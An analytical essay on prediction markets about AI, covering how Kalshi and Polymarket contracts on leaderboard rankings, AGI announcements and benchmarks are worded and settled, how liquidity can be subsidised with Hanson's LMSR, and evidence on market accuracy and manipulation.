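Kalshi's July contracts had nearly $1.7 million in volume, and all of them settled at zero. DeFi Rate warns readers not to add up the prices of the listed Claude models to get Anthropic's chances, because an unlisted Claude model might win. On December 31, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket checks it at noon.

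Contracts also need rules for ties. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* lists the criteria for a weekly contract in order: Arena's "Rank (UB)", score, number of votes, and earlier release date. A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning the low end of their margin of error is above the high end of its own. No model can be clearly better than the one with the highest score, so the first step never changes who wins and only makes the rule harder to read.

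Polymarket has ranked models with equal scores alphabetically by full name, as in the daily contract Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*. How a developer named its models could therefore have decided who got paid. The December 2026 rules compare unrounded scores first, which makes this much less likely.

Both exchanges' monthly contracts use the ranking with style control off. Voters tend to like long answers with headings and lists, and style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how they would have voted without the influence of length and formatting. With it off, a model gets full credit for its formatting. However, Orrery's *Will OpenAI have the #2 AI model at the end of July* is a copy of a 2026 Polymarket contract that used the ranking with style control on.

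### What happened when GPT-5 came out

*Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes a bet made after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Foster McCoy, a day trader, noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5, so he bet $4,500 that Google's Gemini would be the month's best AI. Other bettors came round to his view, and he cashed out within hours, having made $10,000.

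If the $10,000 was profit, his contracts sold for about 3.2 times their cost. No contract is worth more than $1, so he paid at most 31 cents each on average. If the $10,000 included his original stake, that maximum rises to 45 cents.

Polymarket's trading records also suggest that OpenAI had been the favourite. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists traders with their average purchase prices. One paid an average of 26.8 cents for contracts against OpenAI, which implies a probability of about 73% for OpenAI at the time. Others bought contracts on OpenAI at averages between 16 and 52 cents. The OpenAI contract settled at zero and Google's at $1. The averages are undated, so they don't show how much of the fall came in the first few hours.

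GPT-5 had come first on Arena's default display, which has style control on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported this in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) and advised his readers to "always read fine print". The rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* required style control to be off. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* reported that month that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on the leaderboard. Google would also have won an exact tie, because it comes before OpenAI alphabetically.

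The same votes ranked OpenAI first under one setting and Google first under the other. If that was still true on 31 August, the contract's wording determined who got paid.

It's harder to say how much of the price fall came from the wording. Mowshowitz argued that everyone had expected GPT-5 to lead even under these rules, so the fall showed that the model had disappointed. That would be right if traders had understood the rules beforehand, but McCoy made his money because some of them hadn't, so part of the fall corrected their mistake. Both explanations are probably partly true.

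A second contract with style control on would have separated the effect of the contract's wording from the effect of GPT-5 itself. If the contract with style control off had dropped from 73 cents to 20 while the other dropped only from 80 to 75, the wording would explain most of the fall. If both had fallen sharply, GPT-5 itself would explain most of it.

Kalshi ran a pair of contracts like this a year later. One asked whether OpenAI would release its next model, Astra, before 1 October 2026. The other asked whether it would release "a model called GPT-6 or greater" by then. On 2 September the first traded at 98 to 99 cents and the second at 87 to 89 (Hari, 2026, *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*). The gap of about ten cents reflected traders' doubt that the model would be called GPT-6. Anyone who saw only the second contract might have thought that traders expected a delay. On 3 September OpenAI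 released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### What the votes leave out

Even someone who understands the rules perfectly learns only which model Arena's voters will prefer. Voters can judge whether an answer is clear and pleasant, but few will check a long proof or run a large program before voting. Mowshowitz's post reports that GPT-5 set a record of 24.8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so the fall in GPT-5's odds was not good evidence that OpenAI had stopped making progress.

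The gap was even wider in October 2026, when traders gave OpenAI almost no chance of having the month's best model, although a month earlier it had released a model that its president thought might amount to AGI. The traders may still have been right about which company would top the leaderboard.

Developers can also train models specifically to rank well on Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular there. Such a model would climb the ranking without becoming more useful elsewhere.

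*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) presents the most serious evidence of gaming. It found that Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the version they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered several private versions of their own on the real site and found that the method worked even when the underlying models were identical or nearly so.

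The effect comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 15 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between Carbon and Argon. A model with a real 100-point advantage over another would beat it 64% of the time.

The effect of luck should fade if the chosen version keeps collecting votes after release. But if the versions differ in how well they suit Arena's voters, the advantage from choosing the best one will last. Either way, a developer that tests more versions privately has a better chance of winning the contract, and outsiders can't see how many it tested.

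### When a company announces AGI

Other contracts don't use leaderboards and instead pay out if a company announces that it has built AGI. Their prices reflect the chance of an announcement, which readers can easily mistake for a forecast of the technology itself.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays if the company announces that it has attained AGI, and the outcome is "verified from OpenAI" (Solflare's copy, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, April 2026). Traders gave a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. A broader Kalshi contract (Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*) counts an official announcement by any company, and was priced at 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 73% for one before 2031.

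Polymarket's version covers only the period to 31 December 2026. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed it at 12%, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* listed $78,000 in volume and 504 traders.

These prices had not moved much. Some months earlier, Rocket Drew reported in The Information that prices on the two exchanges implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year. He also reported that Manifold's traders, who were betting on AGI itself, thought it about equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

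OpenAI later tested this wording when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios attributed those words to the company in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

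| Contract | What counts | Do Brockman's remarks qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Arguable. He is the president and spoke at a company briefing, but he gave a personal opinion |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Probably not, since he left the verdict to users |
| Kalshi, any company | An official announcement stating explicitly that the company has achieved AGI | Probably not. The rules also exclude phrases such as "AGI-level" |

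Kalshi's broader contract has the best wording of the three, because it lists near misses in advance. Polymarket's contract has a second problem. It relies mainly on official information from OpenAI but also allows for "a consensus of credible reporting", and its rules don't cover a case where newspapers report an announcement that OpenAI denies having made. ClearMarket therefore classes the contract as having several sources and no tie-break.

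Better wording would still leave the price measuring the wrong thing for most readers. A company can build AGI without announcing it, or announce it without having built it. The fair price therefore combines the chance of AGI with the chance of an announcement in each case. These three sets of beliefs all lead to a price of about 14 cents:

| Chance of AGI by the deadline | Chance of an announcement if AGI exists | Chance of an announcement if it doesn't |
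|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 50% | 2% |

In the first row, for instance, the price is 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.13, or roughly 14%. A regulator would want to know which row traders believed, but couldn't learn that from the price. The price would be useful to a business partner or investor who expected the announcement itself to affect the company. A contract that a company can settle by publishing a sentence also fails the appendix's tests of stability and robustness.

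### Benchmarks that change during the contract

A test score seems a better basis for settling a contract because someone other than the trader or the press office measures it, although tests also change, as several did in 2026.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. The company's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate across the whole benchmark would be lower. A contract on whether a model would score 95% would have become partly a bet on how many of the unsolved problems had tests that accepted correct solutions.

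In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, the benchmark it runs, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. A contract that paid if a model solved half of that tier would have required 25 correct answers before the change and 22 after it, on partly different problems. A contract written in May that named only "FrontierMath" would have left the exchange to choose between the versions.

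GPT-6 Astra had two different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark puts AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments where they have to work out the rules for themselves. Models take it through a harness, software that shows them each environment, manages what they can remember and passes on their moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its Standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. For a contract that paid $1 if any model passed 90%, both paying out and not paying would have been defensible.

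### Drafting an ARC-AGI-3 contract

Suppose a sponsor wants to know how soon AI systems will handle unfamiliar tasks without help designed by their developers. A careless writer might word the contract as "Will AI solve ARC-AGI-3 by mid-2027?" The table below rewrites that question clause by clause.

| Clause | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "AI" | Any single AI system, from any developer, whether or not the public can use it |
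| Threshold | "Solve" | A score of at least 90.0%, with no rounding up |
| Test | "ARC-AGI-3" | The Semi-Private problem set, in the version ARC Prize uses on the day trading opens, with the Standard harness from the same day |
| Source | "Official information and credible reporting" | A verified score on ARC Prize's own website. Developers' claims and press reports don't count |
| Deadline | "By mid-2027" | ARC Prize publishes the score by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 30 June 2027. The date of the test run doesn't matter |
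| Corrections | Nothing | The exchange waits 14 days after publication and uses the score then on the website. Later corrections have no effect |
| End of the test | Nothing | If ARC Prize stops scoring systems on this version before one qualifies, the contract pays nothing |
| Examples | Nothing | Astra's 62.7% is too low. Its 99.9% used the wrong harness |

The examples take little effort to write. They show traders how the exchange will apply the rules, and they may reveal a disagreement before anyone has money at stake.

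The contract must specify what happens if ARC Prize drops this version of the test before any system reaches a qualifying score. Suppose the contract pays nothing in that case. If there is a 60% chance of a qualifying score with continued testing, and an independent 20% chance that the version is dropped first, the contract is worth 0.8 × 60%, or 48 cents. A reader who takes 48% as a forecast of AI progress will be too pessimistic.

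Refunding everyone if the test ends would bring back the selection problem of conditional markets, though it seems fairer. Organisations tend to retire a benchmark when models are about to master it. Refunds would then cancel many of the contracts that were about to pay, and the price would give too much weight to the cases where progress had been slow. It's probably simpler to accept the 48 cents and list a small second contract on whether ARC Prize will drop the test. Readers could then use its price to correct the first one, at least roughly.

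The 90% threshold could also prove too easy. The sponsor could then offer several dates or a harder test, while keeping most of the other clauses.

### Who decides what happened

Someone has to decide whether events met a contract's terms, however carefully the contract is worded. At Kalshi, Astral Codex Ten explains, a staff member with good judgement does this. The process is quick and customers know whom to blame, but they have to trust a company that wrote the rules and earns money from the trading.

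Polymarket settles contracts through a system called UMA. An approved participant proposes an answer, which stands unless someone challenges it. If a dispute continues, people who own UMA's cryptocurrency can stake their holdings and vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their stake.

The penalty is meant to discourage careless or dishonest votes, but it applies to anyone who votes against the majority, even when the majority is wrong. A voter who thinks Brockman's remarks count as an announcement but expects most others to disagree does better by voting no. Clear rules reduce this problem because each voter can expect the others to follow the text.

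Voters may also have bets on the outcome. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract, with over $200 million in bets, on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared at a NATO summit in what the BBC and other outlets called a suit, and the contract first resolved to yes. UMA holders disputed this, and the result changed to no. The essay objects that large holders can rule on contracts they have bet on, which damages trust even if they vote honestly.

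Its other cases show how a resolution source can fail. In 2024 Venezuela's government declared that Nicolás Maduro had won the presidential election, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Traders who had bet more than $6 million argued over whether official information or credible reporting should determine the result. Polymarket's AGI contract names the same two kinds of source. In another case, someone allegedly edited an online map of the war in Ukraine to change the result of a contract on territory.

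A contract on the date a US government shutdown would end relied on a federal agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency did not update the page until the 13th, so people who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

The essay proposes using an AI model as the judge. The contract's author would fix the exact model, the instructions and the permitted sources before trading began, so that anyone who disliked these choices could decline to trade. The model would own no cryptocurrency and nobody could bribe it. It could still make mistakes, but the essay argues that traders can allow for these if the model is predictable. Someone could also plant a false story in one of its sources.

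If an AI model is to judge a contract that lasts several years, the exchange would need to be able to store and run the model itself, because companies withdraw old models. Few traders would accept an OpenAI model as the judge of whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

### Changing the rules during trading

Exchanges sometimes publish a "clarification" when events don't fit a contract that people are already trading. Polymarket, for example, had a contract on whether Strategy, a company known for accumulating bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold some the week before. The contract was still trading that morning because Polymarket keeps trading open while people dispute a result.

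Hunter Guo, a 20-year-old student in London, bought thousands of Polymarket contracts that bet on a sale and seemed certain to pay. Polymarket then added a note saying that the sale didn't count because the news had come out after 11:59 p.m. on 31 May. Guo lost $35,000 within seconds, Alexander Osipovich reported in a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Mint. Traders lost $3.8 million betting on a sale, across 1,838 accounts.

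Guo argued that the rule was about whether Strategy sold bitcoin by 31 May, not "whether the world discovered it by May 31". Experienced users replied that Polymarket had refused to consider late information in earlier disputes, and that contracts might never be final if late information counted. The second point is a good one, but precedents are a poor guide for customers who don't know about them, and Guo knew only what he had read on the app and the website.

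The damage went beyond the people who lost money. Investors had been watching to see whether Strategy would abandon its policy of never selling bitcoin, and the company's disclosure of the sale settled that question. If the contract traded at 60 cents that morning, the price reflected a 60% chance that Polymarket would accept Guo's reading. Someone who used the price to learn about Strategy would have been misled, even though every trader knew the facts.

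Kalshi had a similar dispute that spring. After US forces captured Maduro in January, it ran a market on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on 1 June. Traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On 15 April Kalshi announced that if the contracts expired that day, Maduro would win, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president. Maduro's contracts jumped in value and Rodríguez's crashed.

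A user on Kalshi's forum had written in March about "a serious mispricing opportunity", and the next day raised the ambiguity with a member of staff. Kalshi answered that traders can't predict how it will rule and so can't profit from reporting a problem. But traders can profit on average without being certain of the ruling. If Maduro's contract cost 10 cents and the user thought there was a 30% chance of a favourable ruling, they could expect to gain 20 cents by buying it and then asking for a clarification. This rewards traders for reading rules closely, which doesn't improve the forecast.

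In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges in the US, proposed rules that list "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract. The rules would give exchanges a stronger reason to find problems early.

The Strategy problem will come up often in AI contracts, because laboratories finish work long before they publish it. A model might pass a test in December and its developer might announce the result in February. A contract could allow for this delay by paying if the model passes by 31 December and the result becomes public by 31 March. Traders would wait three months longer for their money, but the price would be a forecast of what AI systems could do by December and would depend much less on when somebody published the result.

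## Paying for liquidity

A clear contract on an important question can still attract almost no traders. Trading in a thin market is expensive, so new traders stay away and the market remains thin.

Even a trader who spots a mispriced contract may have little to gain from correcting the price. Whitaker and Mazlish give an example in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024). A contract trades at 50 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 60, but buying $100 worth pushes the price to 60 cents. If she pays 55 cents on average, she gets about 182 contracts and expects to make $9. That has to cover the exchange's fees and make up for the time she spends on research and filing another tax form.

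### Why informed people may refuse to trade

A trader also has to ask why anyone would accept her offer. Suppose an economist and a recruiter both think there is a 50% chance of a large fall in bookkeeping jobs. Each then reads a different private report. Both reports are right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The economist's report predicts a fall, so she now puts the chance at 70% and considers offering 60 cents for a contract.

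If the recruiter's report also predicted a fall, he would see from her offer that the two reports agreed. The chance of a fall would then be about 84%, and he would refuse to sell. He will accept only if his report disagrees with hers, in which case the reports cancel out and the chance is back to 50%. She would be paying 60 cents for something worth 50, so she shouldn't make the offer. By the same reasoning, he shouldn't sell for less than 50 cents. At 50 cents neither of them expects to gain, and any fee turns the trade into a loss for both.

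In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this, now called the no-trade theorem. Private information alone will not make people trade if they start with the same beliefs, are all rational and know this about each other, and have no other reason to trade, such as insurance.

Unlike the traders in the theorem, many real traders are overconfident or simply disagree with one another. Whitaker and Mazlish treat the theorem as an extreme case that a market approaches as its less sophisticated traders leave. They compare trading in such a market to sitting down at a poker table and finding that everyone else is a champion.

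### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Other financial markets avoid this problem because many people trade in them for reasons other than believing they know more than other traders. Whitaker and Mazlish divide traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who try to profit from better analysis. They argue that prediction markets on serious questions don't appeal to any of these groups.

Savers buy shares and bonds because they can expect a return over time. On average, event contracts return nothing before fees and lose money after fees, so no sensible pension fund would hold a broad collection of them.

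Gamblers want quick results. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples. A contract on bookkeepers' wages in two years' time takes longer to settle than either and is much less entertaining to bet on.

Sharps trade where they can win money from the other two groups, and their profits depend on the size of the market. A 1% advantage in a $1 billion market is worth $10 million, twice as much as a 10% advantage in a $50 million market.

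In some large markets, such as those for options and foreign exchange, sophisticated traders mostly trade with each other. Much of that trade is hedging, where one side accepts a worse price in return for protection. Whitaker and Mazlish doubt that event contracts can attract many hedgers, because a firm usually cares about a new law's effect on prices or interest rates, which it can already hedge with existing financial products. In support of their view, Kalshi's most popular markets in early 2024 were about US interest rates, which people could already trade elsewhere.

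The essay predicted that prediction markets would not grow much, but they have since grown enormously. Hanania writes in *Prediction markets need prestige* that this growth disproved the essay's main thesis but supported some of its larger points. Most of the new money went to sport. According to Asterisk, trading on the questions that Schwarz counted as useful peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026. Volume in the median useful market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. Gamblers have therefore not solved the liquidity problem for questions like those about AI and employment.

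Whitaker and Mazlish accept that a subsidy could take the place of the missing savers and gamblers. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* is more hopeful, arguing that paying for early liquidity gives people a reason to do research and trade, and that an active market may then continue without further funding.

### A market maker with a limited loss

The most direct way to start a market is to offer to trade with anyone on either side. Someone who does this without a limit could lose any amount to better-informed traders. With Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a formula for an automated market maker, the sponsor sets the maximum possible loss in advance.

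Let q₁ be the number of "yes" contracts that the market maker has sold, and q₂ the number of "no" contracts, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. The formula uses a cost function:

C(q₁, q₂) = b · ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp(x) is e to the power x, and b is a dollar amount the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises C.

The price of the next "yes" contract is the rate at which C rises as q₁ rises:

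p = exp(q₁/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

Before anyone has traded, q₁ and q₂ are both zero and the price of "yes" is 50 cents. It rises as people buy "yes" and falls as they buy "no", and the prices of "yes" and "no" always add up to $1. A larger b makes the price harder to move. With b at $10,000, a trader has to buy about 400 "yes" contracts, for about $200, to move the price from 50 to 51 cents.

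The maximum loss follows from the cost function. C starts at b · ln 2, so by the end traders have paid the market maker C(q₁, q₂) − b · ln 2. If the event happens, the market maker owes $1 on each of the q₁ "yes" contracts, and its loss is:

q₁ − C(q₁, q₂) + b · ln 2

C(q₁, q₂) is greater than q₁, because b · ln(exp(q₁/b)) equals q₁ and adding exp(q₂/b) inside the logarithm makes the result larger. The loss is therefore below b · ln 2, about 0.69b. The same argument applies if the event doesn't happen. With b at $10,000, the sponsor can lose up to $6,931, however much people trade.

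That limit applies only if the price starts at 50%. If the sponsor starts it at 5% because the event seems unlikely, the sponsor could lose up to b · ln 20, or nearly $30,000.

### How much research the subsidy pays for

Suppose the price is 50% and a researcher correctly concludes that the chance is 80%. She buys until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes 13,863 contracts and costs $9,163. On average these will pay $11,090, so she expects to gain $1,927.

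If her research cost $20,000, b would have to be about $104,000 for her to break even, and the sponsor would risk about $72,000. It costs even more to reward a smaller discovery:

| Researcher's estimate, starting from a price of 50% | Expected gain if b = $10,000 | b needed to repay $20,000 | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $201 | $993,000 | $688,000 |
| 70% | $823 | $243,000 | $168,000 |
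| 80% | $1,927 | $104,000 | $72,000 |
| 90% | $3,681 | $54,000 | $38,000 |

The differences are so large because a researcher with a smaller discovery both makes less on each contract and buys fewer contracts before the price reaches her estimate. A subsidy is therefore poor value for refining an estimate that is already nearly right, and is better spent on questions where research could change people's minds substantially.

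With a maximum loss of $72,000 per contract, Fradkin and Karger's $10 million would cover about 139 contracts. Covering every occupation would take 4,980 contracts, but covering a dozen occupations, with employment and wages at three horizons, would take only 72 contracts and about $5.2 million. The true cost could be lower, because one study of bookkeeping would help a trader with all six bookkeeping contracts.

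But most researchers would want to do much better than break even on average before taking the risk. With b at $104,000, the researcher has to stake about $95,000 and do without that money until the contract pays out. Even if she is right that the probability is 80%, she has a one-in-five chance of losing all of it.

A sponsor can save money by choosing when trading ends. Suppose b is $10,000 and trading is still open when the BLS publishes the employment figure. The first person to read the figure will push the price to almost $0 or $1, and the market maker will lose nearly the full $6,931. On average, $1,927 of that goes to the researcher and about $5,000 to the person who read the figure first. If trading stops just before publication, with the price still at 80%, the sponsor's expected loss is only $1,927. This works for official statistics with a published timetable, but not for an AI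 incident or a company announcement that could come at any moment.

### Who should pay

Whitaker and Mazlish give three reasons why few people subsidise prediction markets. Anyone can read a public price, so most of those who benefit won't contribute. A subsidy has to attract a crowd of traders, while commissioning a forecast means paying one team. The team can also explain its reasoning and answer questions about related events.

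The cost is not a serious obstacle when a large decision depends on the answer. The state labour department in the retraining example could save $2.5 million on average from a market that moved its estimate far enough, so it could afford a $72,000 subsidy by itself. A stronger objection is that the department could spend the $72,000 on several forecasters instead and get a written report from each. A market makes more sense when the department doesn't know whom to hire, or when the people who know most, such as managers who are replacing staff, wouldn't apply for the job.

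*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* suggests that AI laboratories, or firms with a lot at stake in AI, should pay for liquidity, because they have the money and the strongest reason to want the information. These organisations also have the most to gain from a reassuring price. Subsidising both sides of a market doesn't push the price in either direction, but a laboratory that chose the questions could leave out the embarrassing ones. A group of sponsors could reduce this risk by giving the money to an independent body that chooses the questions.

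One reader of the essay worried that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a price that looked precise but added no new information. That could happen if the sponsors also did most of the trading. It is less likely if they only fund the market maker, because people who disagree with the price can then trade against it.

### Paying other people to post offers

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so a sponsor there can instead reward traders who narrow the spread or add to the number of contracts on offer. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* favors this over staking capital on both sides of a contract, which exposes the sponsor to the risk of holding it.

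The people who post the offers take on that risk instead. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 contracts at 29 cents and sell 1,000 at 31. On a typical day 200 contracts trade, and she earns about a cent on each, or $2. But on one day in ten, news raises the true chance to 45%, and somebody buys all 1,000 contracts at 31 cents before she can withdraw her offer. She loses $140, an average of $14 a day. To keep her two-cent spread, she needs a reward of at least $12 a day, or about $4,400 a year. Without it, she will widen the spread or leave, and insiders give her another reason to do so.

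Rewards don't make research cheaper to fund. For a researcher to earn $20,000 by moving the price from 50 to 80 cents, the order book would need about 133,000 contracts for sale, spread evenly between those prices. She would pay an average of 65 cents for contracts worth 80 cents. The traders who posted the offers would expect to lose $20,000 to her, so they would want at least that much in rewards or other profits.

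The two methods do give the sponsor different things for the money:

| | LMSR | Rewards for posted offers |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody trades | Costs nothing | The sponsor still pays for the offers |
| If traders make the price worse | The sponsor gains | The sponsor still pays for the offers |
| When important news is due | Always offers a price | Market makers can withdraw |
| Limit on the cost | The maximum loss | The reward budget |

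The LMSR comes closer than a reward scheme to paying for accuracy. If the event happens and the last price was p, the sponsor's loss is b · ln(2p), which is positive only if trading moved the price above its 50% starting point. A reward scheme pays for a narrow spread around any price, accurate or not, so two market makers who knew nothing about AI could collect rewards for months while the price stayed the same. A sponsor on an order-book exchange could get some of the LMSR's benefits by running a program that posts offers at the prices the formula gives.

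As of May 2026, Polymarket offered sponsorship, and *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* said Kalshi might soon do the same. Kalshi also has a Liquidity Incentive Program and a market maker programme, both cited in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026). Exchanges' own schemes may not help much with markets on AI and employment, because an exchange has most reason to spend money where it can earn it back in trading fees. A sponsor who wants a liquid market on bookkeepers' wages will probably have to pay for it directly.

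Before paying, the sponsor should find out how close to the midpoint an offer must be to earn a reward, whether traders must post offers on both sides, and whether they lose the reward if they withdraw when news breaks. Nobody yet knows how large the rewards must be to produce an informative price, and the essay proposes experiments to find out.

### Whether more trading brings more accuracy

The case for paying assumes that a busier market is a more accurate one. The evidence for this is mixed.

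Schwarz compared volume with accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket, using prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of his sample, those with more volume were more accurate. This was true on both exchanges and for both useful and useless questions. He found no statistically significant relation in shorter markets.

He offers two possible explanations in Asterisk. Heavily traded short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract uninformed traders first and experts later. Or a market with a lot of money in it may have only a few people betting thousands of dollars each.

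The result for longer markets is encouraging because useful contracts on AI and employment would last a year or more. But Schwarz didn't choose which markets got more volume. Long-running markets that attract a lot of trading may also be the ones with the most news coverage and public data, so their prices might have been accurate even with less trading.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found that markets with wider spreads had smaller forecast errors. Read as cause and effect, this would imply that sponsors should pay to widen spreads, which shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The paper attributes the result to selection, because niche markets attract informed specialists and few casual traders. Many wide-spread markets may also be on questions with nearly certain answers, which produce small errors whoever trades them.

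Volume is also an unreliable measure of informed trading. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reports an estimate by Columbia University researchers, not yet peer reviewed, that artificial trading averaged 25% of Polymarket's activity over three years. Much of it was users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts. Genuine traders may also add little information. The Jerusalem Post describes a working paper in which Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that about 3% of Polymarket's traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. The other 97% may still matter, since their losses can give the informed minority a reason to trade.

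### PredictIt's 93% and Polymarket's 67%

The best-known evidence that more money does not make prediction markets more accurate comes from the 2024 US election. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election*, analysed more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt were right, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt limited how much each person could bet, while Polymarket, the largest of the three, did not.

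In these figures, a market counts as right if its price implied more than a 50% chance of what happened. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) calls this directional accuracy. It treats a price of 51% the same as one of 99%, and it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Suppose one exchange lists only safe seats, where every favourite has a 93% chance of winning, and another lists only close races, where every favourite has a 67% chance. Even if both exchanges price these chances correctly, they will score about 93% and 67%.

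The real exchanges did list different questions. Kalshi, and especially Polymarket, had many markets on questions such as the exact margin of victory or whether a candidate would say a particular word, and these markets were the least accurate. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Clinton and Huang found no significant difference in accuracy between Kalshi and Polymarket after allowing for the type of question. Even then, PredictIt was more accurate than both. They also found that markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

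The gap between 78% and 67% is therefore almost no evidence of which exchange had better forecasts. This weakens part of Nechepurenko's argument, which relies on Polymarket having been both the most visible exchange and the least accurate.

A fairer test compares the exchanges on the same contests. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Polymarket had slightly better Brier scores than Kalshi in all seven states compared, for example 0.229 against 0.245 in one. This result isn't decisive, because Donald Trump won all the main swing states. An exchange whose prices leaned a little more towards him would have scored better in all of them, whether through knowledge or luck.

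Kalshi rejected Clinton and Huang's method. Its spokesman, Jack Such, told DL News (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*) that calibration was the true measure of accuracy and that Kalshi was almost perfectly calibrated. His objection to the 78% figure was reasonable, but good calibration doesn't show that prices are informative either.

Clinton replied that the paper wasn't really about accuracy. Its main finding was that the exchanges priced the same event differently, and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. Contracts on Trump and on Kamala Harris should together have cost $1, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't. Opportunities to profit from such differences peaked in the last two weeks, when interest in the election was highest.

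This is a problem for Alexander's view that arbitrage gives everyone a single price to refer to. Arbitrage needs people who can trade cheaply and in large amounts on both exchanges. In 2024 Polymarket was closed to Americans and PredictIt capped bets, so price differences could last even when everybody could see them. Fees would also have made small gaps unprofitable to trade on. A sponsor who wants one widely accepted price should probably put the whole subsidy into one exchange.

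None of these studies assigned liquidity at random, so they can't show what a subsidy would achieve. A sponsor could find out by opening similar contracts on 40 occupations, choosing 20 at random to receive a large subsidy, and comparing the Brier scores when the figures came out. Forty results would reveal only a big improvement, but a smaller one wouldn't justify spending $72,000 per contract.

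### What it costs to push a price

Thin markets are also cheap to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. They randomly chose whether to bet each market's price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or leave it alone. The bets weren't based on any information, so in an efficient market other traders should have fully reversed their effect.

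| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the original gap gone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Some of the markets had settled within the 60 days. Among those still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

Rasooly and Rozzi made tiny bets, leaving out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money to move, worth $2 as a charitable donation. They later repeated the test with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. In 110 of these markets, they moved the price by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved only part of the way back during the six days with complete data.

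Busier markets recovered faster. In the first experiment, markets with an above-average number of traders undid 33% of the change in a week, while the other markets undid 17%. But even the busiest markets in the sample were small, so the results may not apply to markets with millions of dollars in them. According to the paper's model, a push of the same size could last longer in a big market, because it costs more to reverse and other traders may take an expensive bet as a sign that the bettor knows something.

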